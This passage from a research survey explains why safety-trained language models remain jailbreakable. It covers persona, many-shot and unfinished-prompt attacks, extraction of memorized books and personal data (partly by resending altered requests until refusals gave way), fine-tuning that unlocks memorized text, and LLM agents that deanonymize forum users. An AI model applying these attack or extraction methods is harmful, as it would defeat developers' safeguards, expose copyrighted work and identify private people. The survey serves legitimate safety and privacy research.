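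The conclusion depends on h, however. At 1%, the same formula gives a limit of 2, which is useless because the error can never exceed 1. Su and colleagues acknowledge that harmful material must not be too rare. (This is also the quantity that a developer would reduce by removing harmful text from the corpus.)

Their Theorem 2 concerns the model after safety training. Imagine a list of all n responses that the model might give to a harmful concept, H of them harmful. The model's probabilities for the n responses can be plotted as a point in a space that contains every possible set of such probabilities. The harmful zone is the region where the harmful responses together have a probability of at least p. The threshold can be low, since an attacker who can keep asking needs about 1/p tries. Rewording the query can move the point by a distance of up to ε. The chance that an attacker can get the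 model into the harmful zone is then at least

1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

where a is roughly (H − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p)).

Each term has a fairly concrete meaning:

- a grows with the number of harmful responses, H, and so reflects the size of the harmful zone.
- ε√(n − 1) adds the attacker's reach, which counts for more when there are many possible responses.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It converts the sum into an estimate of the share of the space that is harmful or within the attacker's reach.
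- γₛ measures how far training has packed models into the safe region beyond that reach, compared with scattering them evenly over the whole space.

If there are 1,001 possible responses, 101 of them harmful, with p = 10% and ε = 0.05, then a is 0 and Φ is about 0.94. When γₛ is 1, the attacker has at least a 94% chance of success. When γₛ is 10, the guaranteed chance falls to 43%. When it is 20, the bound is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

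Su and colleagues titled the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but jailbreaks are unavoidable only if γₛ stays small enough, and safety training is meant to make it large. A model that gives nearly all its probability to a handful of refusals occupies a tiny corner of a space with a thousand dimensions, so γₛ could be enormous. Su and colleagues reply that people can phrase harmful answers in far more ways than any developer can write safe ones. In the formula, increasing the number of harmful responses from 101 to 501 raises a from 0 to 42, and only an astronomically large γₛ would then protect the model. The theorem doesn't determine which effect is stronger in practice, and nobody has a good way to count the responses.

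### A change to the training objective

Su and colleagues also argue that ordinary preference training helps keep harmful responses available by penalizing the model for diverging from its starting point. InstructGPT's formula contains the same kind of penalty. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible solution makes each response's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/λ). If a harmful response earns 10λ less reward than a refusal, training makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to the refusal. Its probability stays above zero because its old probability and the exponential are both positive.

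For a harmful prompt, the modified penalty compares the new model's response with the starting model's response to a safer version of the prompt, such as one with a reminder about ethical standards attached. The penalty then pulls the model toward safe answers instead of back toward harmful ones. The modification leaves harmless prompts unchanged.

They tested a version of this on one open-weight model against eleven kinds of attack. The average attack success rate fell from 42.00% to 36.95% on the HarmBench benchmark and from 28.40% to 20.89% on AdvBench, a similar set of harmful requests. Helpfulness scores fell from 6.8 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale, though both were above the starting model's 6.3. When they also added the reminder to harmless prompts, safety got worse, which suggests that the benefit came from treating harmful prompts differently from harmless ones.

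The improvement is real but small, and the model was weakly protected to begin with. With ordinary training, it answered 27.5% of the HarmBench requests when they were asked directly. The result supports the idea that the starting model's probabilities carry over into the finished one, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the modified training also leaves harmful responses with some probability.

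### Personas

Role-play attacks are the most direct example of the mixture idea. A prompt that describes a malicious character resembles training text in which such characters speak, so the model gives more weight to the kind of text that would come next in those passages. Wolf and colleagues propose that this is why early ChatGPT users could get around its safety training by assigning it a persona.

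Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests. The formula for the odds suggests a possible reason. A persona prompt is evidence for P₋ only if it is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊. Once a developer has trained a model on many such prompts followed by refusals, the prompts become typical of P₊ too, and the ratio of the two probabilities moves toward 1. If its assumptions hold, the theorem still guarantees that some other prompt would work, but that prompt need not resemble a familiar persona.

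### Long runs of examples

An attacker can also give the model examples of the behavior they want. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with invented conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added a new request. The attack failed on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples but regularly worked with 256. On a test of malign personality traits, around 128 examples were enough for it to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. All of these models date from 2023.

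The effect followed a regular pattern. If n is the number of examples, the average of minus the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability is

C × n^(−r) + K

C sets how resistant the model is at the start, r is how fast it learns from the examples, and K is the level the curve approaches. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of curve for Llama 3.1.

Safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised C but did not reduce r. If K is 0 and r is 0.5, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. This is an obstacle when prompts have a maximum length, but enough additional examples always make up the difference. Anil and colleagues also trained models specifically to resist the attack and got the same result.

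This seems to strongly support the view that safety training lowers the probability of harmful text without removing it from the model. It is also some evidence against the view that attacks work because their form is missing from the safety data, since this data included the form. But the targeted training used prompts with up to ten examples, while the tests of the supervised version used up to thirty, so a model that had learned to resist only short runs of examples would produce much the same result.

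Models learned harmless tasks from examples along curves similar to the attack's, and larger versions of Claude 2.0 learned faster. That suggests the attack relies on the ability to learn from examples, which developers want to keep. The examples don't have to cover the topic of the final request if they are varied. Examples of discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

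One defense, placing warnings before and after a prompt with 205 examples, cut the attack's success rate on deception from 61% to 2%. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt cut it only to 54%. If the model were a simple mixture that gave every sentence similar weight as evidence, a brief warning should not outweigh 205 examples. The model apparently treats some text as an instruction about how to read the rest.

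### Text that invites continuation

Pretraining documents rarely stop halfway through a sentence so that the writer can refuse to finish it. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* examines what happens when a harmful request breaks off partway. Using 210 questions, its researchers compared complete requests with unfinished ones on open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Unfinished requests succeeded more often on every model, though newer models resisted better. When a refusal did come, it usually came after the model had completed the sentence, by which time it had often produced something harmful. (The test counted any trace of harmful content as a success, so the rates are on the generous side.)

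Some types of opening made harmful text much more likely, but hypothetical or self-correcting openings led to less of it than the complete question did. Leaving a sentence unfinished therefore doesn't by itself disable safety training.

The researchers also found individual units inside the models whose activity tracked the ends of sentences. Doubling the strength of these units led to earlier refusals, and quadrupling it made the models drift into unrelated text. Strengthening a different set, which was active when the model was told to keep going, increased the harmful output. These interventions are better evidence than the success rates alone that the tendency to finish a sentence helps cause the failure. The results fit the view's general claim about probabilities, but they can be explained without a hidden ill-behaved part, because a refusal in mid-sentence is unusual in almost any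 kind of text.

### Whether harmful text remains likely beneath a refusal

If safety training leaves harmful text in a model's probabilities, some of it should be measurable even when the model refuses. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, looked for it in four open-weight models. When the models always chose the most likely next token, none gave a harmful answer to any of 100 harmful requests. The researchers then mapped other ways each reply could have begun, following up to two likely tokens at each of eight steps. They used another model to label each branch as harmful or safe, then added up the probabilities of the harmful branches.

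| Model | Harmful answers when always choosing the likeliest token | Probability of harmful branches, plain request | Highest under 18 known jailbreak wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |

Models that looked equally safe differed by a factor of about a hundred in the probability they gave to harmful text. The jailbreak wordings raised these probabilities sharply, as the view predicts. But the two Qwen models, which began with almost as little harmful probability as Llama 3.1, ended far above it. The harmful probability that remains when a model refuses a plain request is therefore a poor guide to how easily a prompt can raise it. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, α alone isn't enough to predict the increase,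 because the evidence that each prompt supplies also matters.

Eight tokens make up only a few words, so the measure mainly detects replies that have started to comply. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether it also predicted full answers by sampling 100 complete replies to each of 540 disguised requests per model and using a separate program to judge them. Requests that scored higher on the measure also tended to produce more harmful replies, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

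*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) provides further evidence by analyzing earlier experiments in which attackers tried each harmful request many times. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. This pattern arises when many requests have a very small chance of success on each attempt, and it would not appear if most refusals were completely secure.

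Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, came closest to testing the reweighting idea. They derived the curve that a model should follow if it treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about which task it faces. The curve has separate terms for the task's initial probability and for how well the model has learned it. They fitted the curve to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and found that the chat version started with lower probabilities for unsafe behaviors. With enough examples, the weight on those behaviors approached its maximum in both versions. Later training had apparently changed the initial probabilities without changing how well the model had learned the behaviors.

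The paper does not call this proof. Across seven chat models, its curve had an average error of 0.163, and three curves that don't assume any reweighting had errors of 0.160 to 0.168. The behavior is compatible with a mixture, but about equally compatible with other explanations.

### Weak points in the proofs

Both proofs assume that a model can still produce harmful responses after safety training. Strictly speaking, it always can, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Many services cut off the least likely tokens when they generate text, though, which removes some responses. The assumption is so easy to satisfy that it isn't very informative. An attacker needs harmful text to become likely after some prompt short enough to send, and a probability above zero doesn't guarantee this.

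Wolf and colleagues' Theorem 1 also requires more than an arbitrary split of the model's distribution into a better and a worse part. The worse part must keep misbehaving after every possible prompt and remain distinguishable from the better part at any length. Wolf and colleagues relax the second requirement somewhat by showing that the gap between the parts can shrink slowly as the prompt grows. If safety training changed how the model continues harmful text, rather than only lowering α, a suitable worse part might no longer exist.

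Arora and colleagues' experiments with small models suggest that this can happen. They trained models on text from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned them to favor one. Light fine-tuning mostly changed which source the models expected. Heavier fine-tuning also weakened their knowledge of the other four, though larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Today's models may be closer to the light case because safety training uses so little data compared with pretraining, but heavier safety training could change that.

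Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, drop the mixture. They represent a prompt as a set of numbers and ask which small changes to those numbers would make the model more likely to answer. They then discard any change that would alter the harmful meaning the model has recognized, and call what remains a "refusal-escape direction". As an invented example, suppose a prompt has only two features, meaning and tone, and small changes to them raise the tendency to answer by 3 and 4 units respectively. The escape direction is then (0, 4), a change in tone alone. A perfectly safe model would have no such direction, because only the meaning would affect whether it refused.

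Chen and colleagues prove that fixed parts of a standard model's design contribute to these directions for almost every input, unless certain exact conditions hold. The adjustable parts would have to cancel those contributions and still support ordinary answers, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness. This theory explains how a model can recognize harm and still comply, as Aziz and colleagues found in rare languages, more naturally than a mixture does. But it also has a gap, because it covers small, continuous changes, while an attacker can only type whole tokens. A direction that has some effect may also be too weak to turn a refusal into an answer.

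None of these results shows that a working prompt is easy to find. Wolf and colleagues construct theirs by sampling from P₋, which no attacker can access. In practice, substitutes were good enough. Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned copy, and Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write their examples. Those attacks took little effort against models from 2023. But a working prompt could just as well exist and take longer to find than any attacker has time for, and a developer who made prompts that hard to find would have solved most of the practical problem.

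The proofs also treat the model as the whole system. Wolf and colleagues allow for a program that picks the best of several replies, but not for a filter that blocks them all. Other theorists have studied such filters. According to *Emergence World* (2026), Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that no algorithm can always determine whether an output has a forbidden meaning. Ball and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, filtering prompts is computationally intractable. Both results concern the worst case, so they rule out a perfect filter but not one that stops nearly every attack people actually try.

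## The view that memorized training text is itself the exposure

On this view, the weakness is the training text that a model's weights store closely enough for the model to repeat, including people's contact details and long passages from novels. Refusals and filters can make this text harder to extract, but even a filter that caught nearly every jailbreak would leave it in the weights. Sometimes an ordinary request extracts it despite these safeguards.

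### Why a predictor memorizes

Memorizing text lowers the pretraining penalty. A short phrase such as "The bank was" has several continuations in the corpus, but a long and distinctive passage usually has only one. After the first fifty words of a novel, the next word is always the same, so the best prediction gives it a probability of 1. A model that predicted every word of the novel this well could reproduce the whole text.

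No model can memorize its whole corpus. The smaller Olmo 3 model has 7 billion weights and was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 850 tokens per weight, so it has to rely mostly on general patterns. Models tend to memorize the text where memorizing reduces the training loss most.

Memorizing a passage reduces a model's total training penalty much more when the passage is repeated in the corpus. Suppose general patterns alone let a model give each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 0.25, and memorizing the passage raises this to 0.98. The penalty per token falls from 1.39 to 0.02, a reduction of about 137 over the passage. If the passage occurs 500 times in the corpus instead of once, the total reduction is about 68,000. The effect is largest for famous text, because even after a developer removes duplicate pages, a well-known paragraph can survive in thousands of other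 pages that quote it. Developers also repeat some text deliberately, as the Olmo team did with its highest-scoring pages.

A model with more weights can store more individual passages as well as general patterns. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that memorization rose with the size of the model and with the number of copies of a passage in the corpus. They also recovered more text when they put a longer excerpt in the prompt, since a longer excerpt leaves less doubt about which text comes next.

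### Testing for memorized text

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, in which a model's weights store a piece of training text in some form, from extraction, in which the model reproduces that text in its output. The two are often confused. Extracting a long passage shows that the model memorized it, but a failed attempt shows much less, because another prompt might have worked.

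Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that the weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training data. For memorized text, these relationships are strong enough that the model could often generate the original, even though it isn't stored as a file that someone could open.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test for extraction. The researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix), and checks whether it produces the other 50 (the suffix) word for word.

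Small differences in the probability of each token compound over a 50-token suffix. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.98, it produces the whole suffix 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 0.90 per token, it does so 0.5% of the time.

Repeated tries help here as they do with jailbreaks, so Hayes and colleagues (2025) proposed a probabilistic version of the test. If one sample produces the suffix with probability p, the chance of getting it at least once in n samples is

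1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, an attacker who takes 100 samples succeeds 63% of the time.

| Probability of each correct token | Whole suffix in one sample | At least once in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Some testers always take the most likely token instead of sampling, which gives a simple pass or fail but can mislead. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 correct tokens in a suffix a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the other 0.4 and a wrong token 0.6 in its place. The test always picks the wrong token and fails, while sampling produces the whole suffix about 24% of the time.

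The suffix has to be long because a model can produce short matches by luck. Cooper gives the field's minimum for claiming extraction as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Suppose the text is so predictable that even a model that never saw it gives each token a probability of 0.5. A five-word phrase of about seven tokens would then match by luck once in 128 tries, and 50 tokens about once in a quadrillion.

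### Personal data in earlier models

Carlini and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration of extracting memorized training text in 2021, using OpenAI's GPT-2. They generated a large amount of text, picked out the passages most likely to be memorized, and confirmed hundreds of them against the training data. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one document in the corpus.

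GPT-2 was a base model that had not been trained to refuse requests. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT, whose training as an assistant normally kept it from continuing arbitrary web text. A repetitive prompt made it stop behaving like an assistant and output training text. For about $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, some containing real people's contact details.

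Much of this information had been on the public web, so it wasn't secret in the ordinary sense. But after someone takes down a web page, a model that memorized it will still contain the text unless the developer manages to make the model unlearn it.

### Whole books from commercial models

Most of these passages were short, but Cooper and other collaborators showed in 2025 that a model can also memorize a whole book. Given only a short opening, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 reproduced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. That was an open-weight base model, without the refusals and filters that companies add to the models they sell.

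Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They could only send prompts and read the replies. They gave each model part of a book's opening lines, held back the rest, and asked it to continue. If an unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the held-back lines, they kept asking for more until the model refused, it produced a phrase such as "The End", or they reached a limit on the number of requests.

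Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

They scored the results by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that appears in the output in long, unbroken and almost exact stretches. Scattered phrases don't count, so a model can't score well through short chance matches. The table shows the results of one run per model on the first Harry Potter novel.

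| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Near-verbatim recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These results are atypical. Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven copyrighted books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 was already known to have memorized heavily, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. But they recovered at least 94% of two copyrighted books and two public-domain books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

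They also warn against ranking the models by these scores, because they used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1's score is especially hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. Its 4.0% therefore measures how well OpenAI's safeguards worked rather than how much of the book the model had memorized.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the attack in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the end of November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service. In December the attack still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now at least a generation old.

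The Gemini and Grok results fit this view best because the researchers did not have to get past a refusal. Someone who blames narrow safety training could argue that Google and xAI had not trained their models to refuse such requests. They may not have, but that doesn't explain why the models had memorized most of a novel.

### The dispute over fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can undo the training that keeps a model from outputting memorized text. Cooper recounts that researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to recover pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

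Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into the original text. They tested the models on summaries of 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data for that test. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book by the paper's measure, and the longest verbatim run exceeded 460 words.

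To test whether the models had only learned to imitate one author's style, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned them on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on 51 books by 32 other writers. The models reproduced the books' text at least as well as before. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, gave similar results on *The Handmaid's Tale*, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories recovered much less text. Liu and colleagues concluded that training on real books restores a model's access to text it memorized in pretraining.

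They also compared three stages of the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights. The base model scored as high as 92% and produced a verbatim run of 2,680 words. Meta's chat version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised the scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%. This supports the idea that later training makes unwanted text less likely without removing it.

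The dispute is about the measure behind these percentages, which Liu and colleagues call book memorization coverage. They generated 100 replies to each summary and looked for every run of at least five words that also appeared anywhere in the book. A word in the book counted as covered if any of these runs included it. They removed any overlap with the summary from these runs and discarded runs left with fewer than five words.

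Cooper argues that this can't show how much of a book a model memorized, for two main reasons. A five-word match is far shorter than the usual 37, so many of the matches could be coincidences. The summaries may also reveal the text. In an invented example, a summary mentions that "Mara, still angry, walks with her brother to the harbor", and the book has the words "Mara and her brother walked to the harbor". A good model could write the book's sentence from the summary without having seen the book. The match would still count in full, because the sentence shares no run of five words with the summary.

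The published results give this objection some support. Of the 243 combinations of book and model, 24 had coverage of 20% to 51% but no run longer than 20 words within the excerpt the model had been asked to write. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on machine-written stories raised its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest run stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues treated the machine-written stories as a control that recovered very little, and Cooper points out that the same score can't then count as recovering a fifth of a book in the main experiment.

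Cooper helped develop the rival measures that Ahmed and colleagues use, and so has a stake in this critique. But Cooper readily accepts that the long runs are real extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text.

The current version of Liu and colleagues' paper includes several checks that Cooper had found missing. One check sorts the covered words by the length of the longest run each belongs to.

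| Test | Average coverage | Share of it from runs of 5–9 words | Share from runs of 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books by other authors | 48.5% | 76.6% | 5.6% |
| Books by the same author | 35.2% | 89.8% | 1.7% |

Most of the coverage therefore comes from short matches. For books by other authors, multiplying the two averages suggests that only about 2.7% of the text came out in runs of 50 words or more. But the figure varies widely between books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in such runs, and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

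Liu and colleagues also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books cover each other by 0.9% on average, and text that the models wrote for one book covers an unrelated book by 11.1%. The main results are well above both figures, so coincidence alone can't explain them. But the check doesn't address the half of Cooper's objection about summaries leaking a book's wording, because the summaries it used described a different book and could not have leaked that wording.

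To check for leaks, they tested whether each summary's similarity to its excerpt correlated with the longest verbatim run that the models produced. The correlations were all between −0.09 and 0.09. This is good evidence that leaks don't explain the long runs, though Cooper had never suggested that they did. It is little evidence about the five-word matches that make up most of the coverage. A correlation could also miss a leak that affected all the summaries to a similar degree, which is possible because GPT-4o wrote them all from the same instructions.

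The most direct check would be to repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ended. The models could not have memorized those books, so any coverage above chance would have to come from the summaries or from good guessing. Without this check, the 85–90% figure isn't a sound estimate of how much of any book a model memorized. The long runs are still strong evidence that fine-tuning releases memorized text, and they make up a large part of a few very popular books.

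The three models had very similar coverage of each book, with correlations of at least 0.90. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data, but the models also received the same summaries, so leaks from those summaries would produce some agreement too. Books with more ratings on Goodreads also had higher coverage (a rank correlation of 0.70), which is harder to explain by leaks and is what one would expect if repetition drives memorization.

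Liu and colleagues also searched for the longest runs in two web corpora, one of them used for Olmo 3. An exact-match search missed about 90% of the runs over 150 words, but a search that ignored capitals and punctuation missed only about 13%, so most of these passages were on the web in some form. They still think that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies, because 80 of the 81 books appear in known pirate collections. That is suggestive, but it shows only that such copies existed.

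The results matter more as evidence of what the weights contain, because the attack isn't a practical way to steal a book. It requires summaries of every page, so the attacker must already have a copy, and the output is scattered across thousands of replies. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o tests alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book.

### Examples from later training

Exact matching can also undercount memorization. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to extract examples from the later stages of training, which developers often regard as trade secrets. Their attack prompts a model with only the special formatting that marks the start of a user's message. This formatting usually appears only in later training, so the model tends to continue with a question like those in that training data.

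Barbero and colleagues used OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public. They generated 100,000 examples and compared each with the closest match in the data. By the usual standard for near-exact text, a similarity score of at least 0.9, the model seemed to have repeated almost nothing. They then used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. By this measure they found at least ten times as much memorized data.

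One arithmetic exercise shows why the two measures differ. The model repeated the question, the correct answer and most of the worked solution, including exponents that had lost their formatting, but it changed all four wrong answers. Few people would doubt that the model had memorized the exercise, and the similarity in meaning was 0.99, but the text similarity was 0.70.

Without such telltale details, similarity in meaning is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned how school exercises usually look can write a new one that resembles an old one. The right measure also depends on the harm. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless to an attacker, but a math problem with different wrong answers is just as good for training another model. When Barbero and colleagues trained a base model on data generated this way, it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

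The same method could help someone plan a jailbreak. An attacker who could extract the developers' safety examples could check which kinds of request they left out, whereas Wei and colleagues had to guess. The method doesn't immediately work on closed models, whose users normally can't control the formatting.

### Whether a model is a copy

Courts have begun to consider whether a model that has memorized a copyrighted work contains a copy of it. Copyright law is national, so a developer who legally trains a model in one country could still infringe copyright by distributing it in another if the weights contain copies. According to Lemley and Cooper, more than a hundred pending lawsuits allege that generative AI infringes copyright, but courts paid little attention to this question until November 2025.

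That month, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, and held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London rejected a similar claim by Getty Images against the maker of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The rulings conflict less directly than the results suggest, because the cases involved different kinds of model and different evidence.

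The Munich ruling was under appeal in January 2026. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction too far by treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a work from the weights as enough for infringement.

The same court went further in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, a company whose model generates music. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reported in July that Suno would have to pay damages. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the court found it enough that the weights had retained part of a song's content and not just general patterns. It did not require the model to store an exact copy, because audio models discard detail by design. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a picture or song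 with some detail lost.

Suno had argued that its model was too small to hold its training data. The court replied that GEMA had claimed only that the model held six songs, and that models tend to memorize works that appear often in the data. The court's reply is arithmetically sound, because a model trained on hundreds of tokens per weight can't memorize everything but can easily memorize a few works it has seen many times.

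The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, is considering a Hungarian publisher's case about Google's Gemini, but the case may not settle the matter. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports that Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, recommended in November that the judges decline to answer the two questions about training, partly because nobody had shown that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles.

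American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy. In 2025, two judges in California held that training on books was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Both noted that the authors had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books, as Ahmed and colleagues point out. A federal judge in New York is weighing the same fair-use question in a group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. Sag, in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, wrote on October 29, 2026 that the motions were still undecided. (Sag had filed a brief in support of fair use.)

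Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a practical approach and find that a model contains a copy only if it is straightforward to extract the work. They consider this the likeliest outcome but an unsatisfying one. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases.)

Under such a rule, the method of extraction would matter as much as the amount of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of a novel on request, which looks straightforward. Extracting a single chapter from GPT-4.1 took more than 5,000 altered requests. If two models had memorized the same book equally well, a court might therefore find a copy only in the one with weaker safeguards.

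## The view that the model's general knowledge is a tool for attackers

On this view, a model's general knowledge is itself a security risk, because an attacker can use it to infer things that nobody wrote down. Pretraining teaches a model how people in different cities talk, how scientific facts fit together and how programmers name their software. A model that had memorized no novels or phone numbers could still help someone identify a stranger. Deleting secrets from the corpus would do little to prevent such attacks, because they don't depend on those secrets.

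### Reading personal details from ordinary posts

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues give the example of an online complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The writer probably didn't mean to reveal where they live, but drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 named the city from that one remark. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives another example, a post that mentions traffic near the Industrial Area, a crowded mall before the sunset prayer, and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The Industrial Area is a district of Doha, and a pupil aged 12 to 17 in 2010 would be 28 to 33 in 2026.

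Clues like these shift probabilities just as the mention of a canoe shifted the likely meaning of "bank" from money to rivers. Suppose one in 300 users of a forum lives in Melbourne, and people there are 200 times as likely as others to mention hook turns. One mention raises the probability that a user lives in Melbourne from 0.3% to 40%. If the user also writes about trams, which people in Melbourne are ten times as likely to do, the probability rises to 87%.

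Staab's team collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles themselves and recording whatever they could infer about each person's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then gave the comments to nine models and compared the models' guesses with the 1,066 human labels they were reasonably sure of. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%. The team estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

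The researchers inferred the correct answers themselves, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers and can't show that a model surpasses them. The humans could also see which Reddit communities the comments came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases. GPT-4 had only the comments, yet it recovered many of the 51 labels that the humans had needed the community names to infer. A check for memorized comments found only a few common links and quotations, so memorization doesn't explain the results.

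After a commercial tool had deleted place names, ages, dates and organizations from the posts, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. The tool worked best on posts that stated a personal detail outright, because such programs don't flag regional slang and local habits as personal information.

### From details to a name

A few ordinary details can identify one person. In a city of 5 million, knowing someone's sex narrows the candidates to about 2.5 million. A five-year age range might leave one in 15 of those, and an occupation shared by one person in a thousand would leave about 170. One more detail that applies to one person in 200 probably leaves one person. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postal code, sex and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans.

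Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models could identify people by name from their posts. They began with 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the model's answers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then gave the summary to an agent, a model that can search the web and decide what to look up next. The agent named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. Its recall, the share of users it correctly identified, was 67%, and its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90%.

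In a larger experiment, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the one belonging to each person. For comparison, they adapted a method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had used in the 2000s to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
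| Older method, comparing lists of attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Comparing profile summaries by similarity in meaning | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same, with a model reasoning about the closest matches | 54.2% | 45.1% |

These figures assume that everyone the attacker looks for has an account in the pool. Let π be the share of people who do, R the recall among them, w the rate of wrong guesses among them, and f the rate of guesses about people who have no account there. Then

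precision = πR / (πR + πw + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an attacker matches 45% of account holders to the right account and 0.4% to the wrong one, and also matches 0.5% of people who have no account to someone else's. If everyone has an account, 99% of the attacker's matches are correct. If only one person in a hundred does, 47% are. The attacker can make fewer mistakes by guessing only when the evidence is very strong, but will then identify fewer account holders.

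In a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues calculated that recall would still be about 9% at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. For that to be true, the attack could make no more than about one false guess per million people without a match. A strict version of the attack made no false guesses in the test, but the test included only 5,000 such people, which is much weaker evidence than a rate that low requires.

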